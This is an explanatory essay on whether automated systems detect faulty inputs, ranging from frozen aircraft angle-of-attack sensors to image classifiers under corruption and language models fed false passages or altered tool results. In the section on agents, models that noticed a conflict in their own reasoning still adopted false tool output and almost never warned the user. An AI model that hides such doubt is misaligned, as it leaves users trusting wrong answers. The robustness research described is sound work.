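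XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and a crew flew it from Perpignan in southern France to check its systems. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level cruise and stayed in place for the rest of the flight. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the bureau's final report traces the blockage to a rinse three days earlier. Nobody had properly masked the sensors, so water got inside at least two of them and later froze. The two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees.

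Those angles are normal for cruise, so the frozen readings were roughly correct at first. Albright, a pilot who writes accident case studies, repeats the BEA's finding that the aircraft's monitoring did not warn the crew about the blockage of sensors 1 and 2, which had stuck at nearly the same time and angle. Comparing their readings would have shown close agreement.

About an hour into the flight, the crew decided to check the stall protection by slowing down until it activated. Airbus's manual specifies 14,000 feet for such checks, but they did it at about 3,000. As the aircraft slowed, its true angle of attack rose while sensors 1 and 2 kept reporting cruise values, so the protection never activated. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were also too low, because the computers calculated them from the same frozen readings.

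Sensor 3 was working, and it set off the stall warning at 99 knots. The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabilizer fully nose-up. The aircraft then rolled and pitched so violently that its airspeed readings diverged. The flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched off automatic trim. A message to trim by hand appeared, but the pilots did not do so, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

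### What happened to the third sensor

The BEA found that the correct reading from sensor 3 reached the stall warning but did not activate the stall protection. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's federal accident investigation bureau, describes a similar failure on a larger aircraft of the same family, an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao in November 2014. Its flight computers could ignore or reject a correct third sensor. They compared each reading with the mean of all three and rejected any sensor whose reading was too far from it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both passed, the computers calculated the angle of attack from those two alone.

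When two sensors share an error, the mean is closer to their readings than to the correct one. Suppose two sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5. The mean is 3.5, so the stuck sensors are each 1 degree away from it and the correct one is 2 degrees away. If two readings are equal, the third is always twice as far from the mean. Even if the third sensor stays within the threshold, the computers do not use its reading. If the A320 near Perpignan followed the same rule, its protection would have ignored sensor 3 whether or not the computers had formally rejected it.

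On the A321, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb. The angle at which the stall protection activates falls as the aircraft flies faster, and it eventually dropped below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute later, the computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a correct angle of attack. The captain stopped the descent but had to keep pulling back on the sidestick to stay level.

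The aircraft's fault display also listed sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested checking the angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switching off air data unit 3. The crew tried this, but nothing changed. The technicians then examined the readings and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Nearly an hour after the trouble began, the crew switched off unit 2. This disabled the stall protection, and they could fly normally again. Airbus then issued an emergency procedure telling pilots in this situation to switch off two of the three air data units.

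The Perpignan aircraft had information that could have revealed its frozen angle-of-attack sensors. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The difference, a residual between different kinds of measurement, was large enough to trigger a message asking the crew to check the weight. The BEA found that the crew did not notice the message. Even if they had, they would still have had to work out the cause, because the message did not mention the sensors.

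### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a flight control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) acted on false readings from a single sensor. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

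According to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the Indonesian investigators concluded that MCAS on the Lion Air flight relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. The aircraft had a second sensor on the other side. According to Code7700, each of the two flight control computers could access the other's information, but the design did not let them use it for this purpose.

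Mechanics had fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash. It read 21 degrees off, and Medcom.id reports from the investigators' briefing that the installation test did not reveal this. Comparing the two sensors would have made a bias this large obvious. The aircraft was supposed to have an alert for such a difference, but it was not working, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. On the flight before the crash, the pilots got alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, because the false angle had affected those too. The defect entry after that flight was incomplete, so the fault remained when the aircraft took off again.

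On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor gave a false value shortly after take-off, before MCAS first activated, according to BEA comments on the final report. Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors, World of Aviation reports. A function that is rarely needed can stay off when the sensors disagree, whichever one is wrong.

### How rare these failures are

Accident reports are good evidence about mechanisms. For Qantas flight 72, investigators ruled out turbulence and the pilots' inputs as the cause of the first dive, and worked out that the decisive spike lasted between 0.4 and 1 second. Few experiments on machine learning models trace a single failure this closely, but the investigators still never found what triggered the fault in unit 1.

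The reports are much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen, because investigators study flights on which something went wrong. According to the ATSB, the Qantas upset was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The spike fault had appeared three times in more than 128 million operating hours for that model of unit, and the other two episodes did not cause a dive. The upset rate was within the limit certification rules allowed for an event of this severity.

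One event in 28 million hours leaves the true rate very uncertain. If such upsets happen independently and at a constant rate, that record is compatible with a rate anywhere from about one per 5 million hours to one per 1.1 billion hours. The three spike episodes may not be independent, since two involved the same unit on the same aircraft.

Flight hours are also a poor measure of how well the comparison works when there is a fault, because the sensors were presumably fine in nearly all of those 28 million hours. A better measure would be the share of sensor faults that the comparison missed. For the spike fault, one of three known episodes led to a dive, but three episodes are too few to estimate a rate. For other faults, successes are undercounted because an accident report is unlikely when the comparison rejects a bad sensor.

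The reports do not show that a sensor fault alone was enough to cause a crash. The A320 flew for more than half an hour with two frozen sensors before the crew slowed it to test a protection that those sensors had disabled. The Indonesian investigators also criticized Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS, and the BEA argued that the Ethiopian report had not properly analysed why the crew acted as they did.

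Accident reports don't show how often individual sensors get stuck at a false constant value, but routine flight recordings could. During the A321 investigation, the BFU received analyses of airline data meant to measure this. The airlines had used different methods, which the BFU did not fully know, and its interim report gave no rate.

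## Experiments with image models: does abstention survive corruption?

Theory does not settle whether a model's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy when an image degrades. Image classifiers are convenient for measuring this because a researcher can blur a labelled photograph by any amount and still know the correct label.

### The standard test

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on clean images and leave it unchanged from then on.
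2. Take a test set with known labels and make corrupted copies of it, with each type of corruption at several grades of severity.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its answers and confidence scores.
4. Compare accuracy, calibration error and selective risk at each grade with the values on clean images.

The pictures and labels are otherwise the same, so any change in the results comes from the corruption.

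The design goes back to two papers from 2019. In one of them, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by running ImageNet photographs through algorithms that imitate noise, blur, bad weather and digital artefacts. It has 15 main types of corruption at five severities each, and CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. They studied accuracy, and found that although image networks had improved enormously between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet in 2015, there was almost no change in how well they withstood corruption relative to their performance on clean images.

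Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to confidence in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Researchers had already proposed many ways to improve networks' uncertainty estimates, hoping that users could rely on a well-calibrated score to decide when to distrust an output. But as far as Ovadia and colleagues knew, nobody had rigorously compared these methods at scale on shifted data. One of their results, as Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Beyond Accuracy*, was that temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even a moderate shift.

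Newer models do become less certain on corrupted images, but not by enough. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tests three families of models that match images to text. For each image, a conformal method returns a set of labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. Under the strongest noise, the average set grew to between 146 and 271 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Yet for one family, SigLIP, only 53% of these sets contained the right label.

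### Measuring the gap below the best possible curve

When corruption lowers accuracy, selective risk rises even if the confidence score still ranks answers perfectly. To separate the two effects, Rabanser and Papernot compare a model with an ideal score that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. Let a be the model's accuracy on all inputs and c the coverage. The best possible accuracy among the accepted answers is then

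1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The selective classification gap Δ(c) is this best possible accuracy minus the accuracy the model actually reaches at coverage c.

Suppose a model would be right on 80 of 100 images and answers only the 90 it is most confident about. With perfect ranking, 80 of the 90 answers would be right, or 88.9%. If only 76 are right, accuracy is 84.4%, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. Now suppose heavy corruption leaves the model right on only 15 of the 100 images. Even with perfect ranking, only 15 of the 90 answers would be right, or 16.7%, because withholding ten answers removes only 10 of the 85 errors.

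Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to ambiguous images, the classifier's limits, ranking errors, small test sets and a remainder that includes data shifts. Their experiments, which included CIFAR-10-C at several severities, showed that shifts widen the gap separately from the other causes. They recommend training methods designed for shifted data.

Averaging the gap over all coverage levels gives the excess area under the risk-coverage curve. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, measured it for a standard network, ResNet110. The average gap was about 0.8 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.3 on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell from 0.90 to 0.80.

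### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues ran a much broader test on satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. As is common with such encoders, the researchers kept them frozen and trained only a small classifier on top. For whole images, this was a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the embedding per label and then applies a softmax.

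They used nine datasets. Four ask for one label per image, and five ask for a label for every pixel, for example to mark buildings or the borders of fields. Each type of corruption had five grades:

- Simulated cloud and shadow covered from about 20% of the pixels to the entire image.
- Sensor noise imitated a degrading detector.
- Motion blur smeared the image along the direction of flight.

Lehmann and colleagues applied the cloud corruption only to the four whole-image datasets, because the task in one of the others is to find clouds. The table gives averages over the 16 encoders on those four datasets. Its last column is an estimate of average confidence, calculated by adding the calibration error to the accuracy. The estimate is exact if a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, and nearly all the models were overconfident overall on corrupted images.

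| Images | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise, grade 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Confidence fell far more slowly than accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy dropped by 69 percentage points and confidence by only about 20. Under the heaviest noise, the models were wrong on 92% of images but still about 75% confident on average. This is discouraging because cloud and noise remove information, and confidence seemed most promising for that kind of corruption. The datasets have between 10 and 45 labels, so a model that fell back on the label frequencies would normally have been much less confident.

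The pixel-labelling datasets showed the same trend. At the highest grade, calibration error averaged 3.5 to 4.8 times its clean value under blur and 7.3 to 8.3 times under noise, depending on the group of encoders.

An encoder's calibration on clean images did not predict its calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration error on clean images and again under grade 3 cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, had the worst calibration on clean images but the best under cloud from grade 2 upwards.

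### Abstaining under cloud

To test abstention, Lehmann and colleagues discarded the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. The improvement shrank towards zero as corruption severity rose, and for a few encoders it turned slightly negative. They conclude that abstention cannot avoid confident errors.

This test makes abstention look worse than it is, because the gain has to shrink as the cloud gets heavier, however good the confidence score is. By the formula above, abstaining with a perfect score would gain 9.3 percentage points at 90% coverage on clean images, but only 3.8 under grade 3 cloud and 1.7 under grade 5.

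The excess area, which is more informative, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under grade 3 cloud and 0.201 under grade 5. Perfect ranking would give an excess area of 0. Random ranking would give −a ln a, where a is accuracy, or about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the three average accuracies. By this rough calculation, the models' excess area was a quarter of the random value on clean images, half under grade 3 cloud and 70% under grade 5. Under cloud, confidence was much less useful for finding errors, but still better than random ranking.

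A working system also uses a fixed confidence threshold rather than a fixed coverage. If its operator set the threshold on clean images, the system would answer less often as confidence fell. Lehmann and colleagues do not report how much coverage would fall, so their results do not show what the system's selective risk would be under cloud.

They also conclude that a model's own confidence cannot reveal the shift. This conclusion goes further than their test, which measured how well confidence ranks the answers within one condition. A drop in average confidence from over 0.80 to about 0.65 should be easy to notice over a few hundred images. An operator tracking that average might well learn that something was wrong with the images, but not which answers to discard.

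### Three remedies that did not restore calibration

Lehmann and colleagues tried three common remedies on the whole-image datasets.

The first was temperature scaling, with its constant fitted on 400 clean images from each dataset. Under grade 3 cloud, it raised the average calibration error of the satellite encoders from 0.400 to 0.403, and that of the encoders trained on ordinary photographs from 0.241 to 0.251. The constant corrects miscalibration on the images used to fit it. These models were almost calibrated on clean images, so there was little to correct, and the clean images contained no information about cloud. Fitting it on cloudy images might have helped, but an operator usually has no labelled examples of a fault before it happens.

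The second was a deep ensemble of five linear probes with different random starts, which helped some encoders and not others. For OLMo-Base, a satellite encoder, it cut the calibration error under grade 3 cloud by 0.09, from 0.44. For Prithvi, another satellite encoder, it cut the error by 0.03 at grade 3 but raised it by 0.03 at grade 5. This is a weak form of ensemble because all five probes receive the same embedding and cannot recover information that cloud has erased from it.

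The third remedy replaced the linear probe with a Gaussian process, which keeps a probability distribution over many functions from embeddings to labels that fit the training data. Averaging these functions lowers the confidence where they disagree. This roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The Gaussian process was also harder to train, and the researchers had to simplify it after the first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

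That trade is worthwhile only if bad images are common enough. If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.25 on severely clouded images and rises by 0.07 on clean ones, the average error improves once more than about 22% of images are severely clouded. If the fault is rare, the operator would accept a higher error nearly every day to reduce it on very few days.

### Embeddings that barely move

To find out why confidence stayed so high, Lehmann and colleagues examined the embeddings using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of images is arranged in the embedding before and after corruption. CKA is 1 if the arrangement is unchanged apart from rotation and uniform scaling, and it approaches 0 as the two arrangements become unrelated.

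Averaged over conditions, CKA was about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for those trained on ordinary photographs. The satellite embeddings changed less but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. This is possible because CKA depends mainly on the directions in which embeddings vary most. Corruption can destroy a small difference that separates two labels while leaving the broad arrangement of the embeddings intact.

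A linear probe computes its confidence from the embedding alone. If the embedding hardly moves, the logits hardly move, and the confidence stays where it was. The measurements fit this account:

- Among the satellite encoders, confidence was almost unrelated to how far an image's embedding had moved (a correlation of −0.07). For the other trained encoders it fell somewhat as the movement grew (−0.17).
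- About 14% of the satellite encoders' answers were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and came from images whose embeddings had moved more than the median. For the others the figure was 6%.

The evidence is correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, doesn't fit the pattern. Its embeddings were rigid, with a CKA of 0.79, but it had the fewest confident errors of this kind, about 3%. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training. Encoders for ordinary photographs are often trained on blurred and recoloured images, which may have made them react to blur. Lehmann and colleagues say that only a controlled experiment could establish the cause.

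They also kept the encoders frozen throughout, so they did not test whether retraining a whole network for the task might change how its confidence behaves under corruption.

### Methods that abstain better under corruption

Other researchers have improved abstention on corrupted images, usually by changing how the network learns or how it computes its score.

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, trained networks to give low confidence to images they were likely to misclassify. They trained a network normally, then ran it on a separate validation set and collected the images it got wrong. They then continued training with an extra penalty that pushed the predicted probabilities for those images closer to equal across all labels. All these images were clean, so the network learned nothing specific about the corruptions in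 the test.

With the new method, accuracy among the most confident 90% of answers on CIFAR-10-C rose from 59.6% to 64.1%. Part of the gain came from a better classifier, since accuracy on all images rose from 56.4% to 59.4%. The ranking of answers by confidence also improved. At this coverage, accuracy was 1.9 percentage points below what a perfect ranking would give, down from 3.1. An ensemble of five separately trained networks reached 61.8% and ranked its answers about as well as the new method, with a gap of 1.8 points. Unlike the five probes in the satellite experiment, these networks each had their own features.

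Choi and colleagues also tested naturally occurring changes in the data. On tissue slides from hospitals outside the training set, accuracy at 90% coverage rose from 70.4% to 82.5%, mostly because the classifier itself improved. On satellite images from later years, it rose only from 55.2% to 56.2%, while the ensemble reached 58.6%.

Zhu and colleagues looked for flat minima, which are settings of a network's weights where small changes barely affect the loss. They reasoned that a correct answer with a wide margin over the alternatives should survive such changes, so a flat minimum should separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. They combined two known techniques, one that averages the weights from several points late in training and one that computes each training step at the nearby weights where the loss is highest.

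For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10-C, this raised the average AUROC for detecting errors from 0.80 to 0.85, and two other types of network improved by about 0.04 and 0.05. The improved network still detected errors less well on corrupted images than the ordinary one did on clean images (AUROC 0.90). With the threshold set to accept 95% of the right answers on corrupted images, the improved network also accepted 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 70% before.

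### Likelihood-ratio scores

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, left the classifier alone and changed the score. They started from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, treating correct and incorrect answers as the two groups to tell apart. The best score for an input x is then the ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w the density of those it gets wrong. Nobody knows these densities, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from the classifier's features. For each class, they compute the average features of the training images that the classifier gets right and, separately, of those it gets wrong. A new image gets a high score if it is much closer to an average from the first group than to one from the second. Another version uses distances to the nearest individual training images.

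They also combined these scores with the logit margin, an existing score equal to the largest logit minus the second largest. Temperature scaling cannot change how the margin ranks images, because dividing every logit by the same constant also divides every margin by that constant.

The table compares three scores on CLIP, which matches images to text, and EVA, a conventional classifier. The measure is the excess area divided by that of a random score, so 0 means perfect ranking and 1 means random ranking. The combined score is the version that uses class averages.

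| Model and test images | Largest probability | Logit margin | Margin combined with likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, clean ImageNet | 0.542 | 0.246 | 0.197 |
| CLIP, clean and ImageNet-C | 0.328 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| CLIP, clean and sketches | 0.524 | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| EVA, clean ImageNet | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| EVA, clean and ImageNet-C | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.143 |
| EVA, clean and sketches | 0.319 | 0.197 | 0.172 |

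On the sets with ImageNet-C, the combined score cut the measure by about half for CLIP and a third for EVA. Well over half of that improvement came from the margin alone. The margin requires no extra data or training, so an operator who uses the largest probability could switch to it with little effort, although it did slightly worse than the largest probability in Heng and Soh's test on product reviews.

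These gains do not show that the new scores solve the problem of corruption. CLIP's improvement was larger on clean images than on the set with ImageNet-C, so the new score is better in general, not specifically more resistant to corruption. Heng and Soh also mixed clean and corrupted images in each test. A score can do well on such a mixture partly by being lower for corrupted images, which the classifier gets wrong more often. That advantage disappears if every image is corrupted, as may happen when a camera fails. Lehmann and colleagues tested this harder case.

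The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not guarantee good results on a new fault either. It applies to the true ratio for the inputs the system receives, but Heng and Soh estimated the ratio from training images. Images from a broken sensor may produce features close to those of images the classifier previously classified correctly.

### How real faults differ from synthetic corruption

The highest corruption grades are often harsher than the changes a system faces in use. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes in location, sensor and date, on which the accuracy of satellite models fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent. In their own tests, accuracy fell by more than 80 percent under the heaviest cloud. EarthShift did not measure confidence, so we can't tell from it whether confidence tracks accuracy more closely when the damage is milder.

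Benchmarks can also underestimate how robust a deployed system is. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that tests like ImageNet-C do this in many applications, because they assume that the model has no information about a corruption even after processing many examples of it. A camera with a fogged lens produces thousands of foggy images in a row, and a system could use that repetition to adapt or to raise an alarm.

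A fault can also be more dangerous when it repeats. Lehmann and colleagues generated the random parts of their corruptions separately for each image, so a cloud that hid the decisive object in one picture might miss it in the next. But a scratch on a lens stays in the same place, and if it resembles a road, the classifier may make the same confident mistake in every frame. An average selective risk of 10% could mean that every camera has that error rate or that a tenth of the cameras are always wrong.

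Many real faults affect only part of the image data, as when one colour channel fails or a transmission error replaces a strip of the image. The standard tests mostly degrade the whole picture, and assuming that a smaller fault does less harm would be risky. A failed channel could shift the colours enough to change the model's answer while leaving every edge sharp, which might keep its confidence high.

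The standard corruptions also leave out plausible but false content, such as a clear picture from yesterday that a frozen camera keeps sending. Blur, noise and cloud all leave visible traces, so these experiments cover only faults that a score computed from the image might detect.

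## Experiments with language models and agents: false documents, conflicting media and wrong tool results

A false sentence or number in a language model's input can look exactly like a true one. Researchers study such errors by changing what the model reads while keeping the question and its correct answer fixed. Some record only the model's answer, while others also record its confidence, either as the probability of the token (a word or part of a word) that gives the answer or as a number the model writes in its response.

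### Missing and damaged evidence

The mildest change to the input is to remove evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts images, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with 15 to 18 frames from each video and then with only 6. The model's average stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804. Its average token probability, which Ortiz measured in separate runs with a simpler prompt, rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not show when it lacks evidence.

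The results support a weaker conclusion. A third of the questions were of a type that a single frame can answer, so removing two thirds of the frames removed less than two thirds of the relevant information. The error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence by about 4 percentage points, and the stated confidence fell by about 3. With a confidence threshold of 0.71, the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9% while coverage fell from 64% to 54%, which is how selective prediction should work. In Ortiz's example of overconfidence, the model saw six frames and wrongly described how one dog held another down. Its confidence was 0.70, so this threshold would have rejected the answer.

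Another of Ortiz's tests is better evidence of a problem. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy in the token-probability runs fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested 14 models on 273 questions that combine text, pictures or video, and sound. They damaged the inputs in 14 ways, such as dropping words, adding visual noise and muting sound, while keeping them readable. At the highest severity, dropping words lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84% to 73%, and visual noise lowered it to 74%. Low resolution and one type of blur had almost no effect. These figures probably understate the harm, because annotators had removed the damaged pictures and recordings they could no longer interpret, about 36% of those at the highest severity.

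With heavy visual noise, all 14 models were less accurate when the text was lightly damaged than when it was heavily damaged. This may be because models rely less on text that is obviously damaged. Light damage would then be more dangerous because it is harder to notice. The researchers measured accuracy but not confidence, so we don't know whether confidence would have fallen.

### Channels that contradict each other

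In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested models with conflicting video, sound and text. Each item in their test, OMD-Bench, starts with a video, a sound recording and a text that all present the same thing, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar. People could recognize it from any one of the three 93% to 95% of the time. The question asks for a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The researchers then replaced every combination of the video, recording and text with material about something else. With 255 questions, eight combinations, and both real and AI-generated recordings, this made 4,080 items.

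Every question included the option to abstain. Human annotators chose the answer that the most channels supported, and abstained if no single answer had the most support. One true channel was nearly always enough for them to answer correctly, because a false channel competes with a true one only if it supports another answer on the list.

The table shows the results for ten models answering the items with AI-generated recordings without step-by-step reasoning. The last column gives the lowest and highest average confidence among the eight models that provided token probabilities.

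| Channels replaced | Human abstention | Average model abstention | Average model accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 90% | 92% to 100% |
| One | 0% | 10% | 81% | 86% to 99% |
| Two | 1% | 24% | 62% | 79% to 99% |
| Three | 98% | 52% | 53% | 68% to 97% |

The models abstained too often when one channel was still true and not often enough when all three were false. When all three were false (the last row), the models' confidence was far above their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 averaged 97% confidence and had 60% accuracy, while VideoLLaMA2, an open model that rarely abstained, had 73% confidence and 16% accuracy. High confidence is not in itself an error in this case, because abstaining usually counts as correct and a model can rightly be confident that it should abstain.

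Every model's confidence fell as more channels became false, so an operator who tracked average confidence over many inputs might notice that something was wrong, as with clouded satellite images. Individual wrong answers are harder to flag. With two false channels, accuracy averaged about 61% over both types of recording, but every model's average confidence was at least 78%.

The text, video and sound are redundant, so comparing them would often expose a false one. Al Nazi and colleagues found that the models rarely compared the channels and mostly relied on the text. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the video and almost nothing for the sound. In each case the other two channels still agreed, so a majority vote would have found the right answer.

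Asking the models to reason step by step raised their confidence further. For six of the eight models, it was at or near 100% no matter how many channels were false. This is likely because the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the final answer letter, and the reasoning has usually settled on an answer by then. The probability then mostly measures whether the letter matches the reasoning, so it can reach 100% even when the reasoning's conclusion is wrong.

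Reasoning brought the overall abstention rates of eight of the ten models closer to human rates, partly because models abstained less when a true channel remained. But six of the ten also abstained less when all three channels were false, at least on the AI-generated recordings. In those cases, Gemini 2.0's abstention rate fell from 81% to 51%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The list of answers also made the task easier. Two models lost 25 percentage points of accuracy without it, even when every channel was true.

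### False passages among retrieved documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) studied how false passages affect the confidence a model states in words. It tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. With Wikipedia passages from ordinary search software, the average calibration error was above 0.4 for every model.

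To find out why, Liu and colleagues wrote their own passages with the help of another model. Each question came with a passage that supported the correct answer, either by itself or alongside two others. The two extra passages supported a wrong answer, covered the topic without answering the question, or were unrelated to it. They give detailed results for two of the models on two sets of factual questions.

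Adding two passages that supported a wrong answer left the models' stated confidence about the same as with the true passage alone, although their answers became less reliable. Calibration error rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other, and AUROC fell by 9.1% and 16.1%. Adding useless passages raised the stated confidence, even when the passages had nothing to do with the question.

The false content in this experiment was detectable because two passages that contradict a third are easy to distinguish from a single true passage. The total variation bound therefore does little to limit how well an alarm could work, but the model's stated confidence didn't respond to the contradiction. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer because the false passages outnumbered the true one, but a check for disagreement would have raised the alarm.

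Liu and colleagues then trained the models on about 2,000 examples to make such a check. The model first judges whether each passage can answer the question, then whether the passages agree, and then answers and states its confidence. If the passages conflict, it should ignore them and answer from its own knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B, this training lowered the average calibration error over four question sets from 0.41 to 0.27 and raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75. Training on the same answers and confidence numbers without the intermediate judgements gave a calibration error of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.69.

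Part of the gain seems to come from comparing the passages, which is a crude way to compute a residual. The comparison probably would not help if the search returned one plausible false passage and nothing to contradict it, because the input would give no sign of the error.

### Agents that pass on wrong tool results

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and decides what to do next based on the results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results of three tools for 14 models:

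- For web search, another model rewrote real search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. Each question had one fixed false answer, so searching again would usually bring it up again.
- For document summaries, a second model (a sub-agent) reported on papers and novels that the main agent could not read itself. The researchers replaced a main claim in each summary with a false one.
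- For calculations, they multiplied or divided every number that the code printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and flipped the sign in half of the problems.

The researchers' main measure is the adoption rate, the share of cases in which false content returned by a tool appeared in the agent's final answer. An agent can reasonably adopt a tool's result when the model does not know the answer, so they also measured adoption on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

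| Tool | False results adopted | Adopted where the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These averages are for plausible errors, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, in answer to a question about the German chancellor. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as the number 11, and was 36.9% for invented names and implausible numbers.

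Stronger models were also vulnerable. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false answers. They adopted 33% to 40% of the false answers even on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

Adopting the false answer is sometimes defensible. If a model's training data names one chancellor and a search result names another, the office may well have changed hands. But the agents also gave up more than half of their correct answers about facts that never change, where this explanation does not apply. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results.

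Errors also spread when a task needed several tools. Six models had to find a fact and then use it in a calculation. Their accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results and between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones.

The agents rarely told the user about any doubt. In search and code runs where they adopted the false content, 4.2% of the final answers contained a warning, or 1.5% excluding Muse, a model that warned far more often than the others.

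The models' reasoning often did contain doubt. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In code runs where these models adopted the wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and included the correct number 73% and 64% of the time. For GPT and Gemini models, the researchers could read only summaries. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's summaries mentioned a conflict in 63% of the search runs with a false final answer, but none of those answers warned the user.

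### Adoption and confidence

The adoption rate measures what an agent did, not how confident it was. If one agent adopts a false search result with 55% confidence and another does so with 99%, both count as adoptions, but an 80% confidence threshold would withhold only the first answer. The 68% adoption rate therefore does not mean that a confidence threshold, which Yang and colleagues did not test, would miss 68% of false results.

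The agents' warnings are closer to an alarm, but a user who relied on them would miss about 96% of the wrong answers in these runs. However, the agents were not specifically instructed to warn anyone, and a numerical confidence score from them might have been more useful. The Qwen reasoning suggests this, because it contained information about the conflict that a score could have reflected.

### Checking only when in doubt

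An agent can also act on its doubts by checking a result before using it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) compared required and optional checks. They gave 31 mathematical problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and altered at most one tool result per attempt. For example, when an agent asked for the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3, the tool returned 88/5 instead of 16.

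With unaltered tools and no extra checking, both models solved every problem they answered in the required form. The table shows how many they solved after receiving a false result.

| Checking policy | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 (72%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| Required review before the final answer | 28 of 28 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
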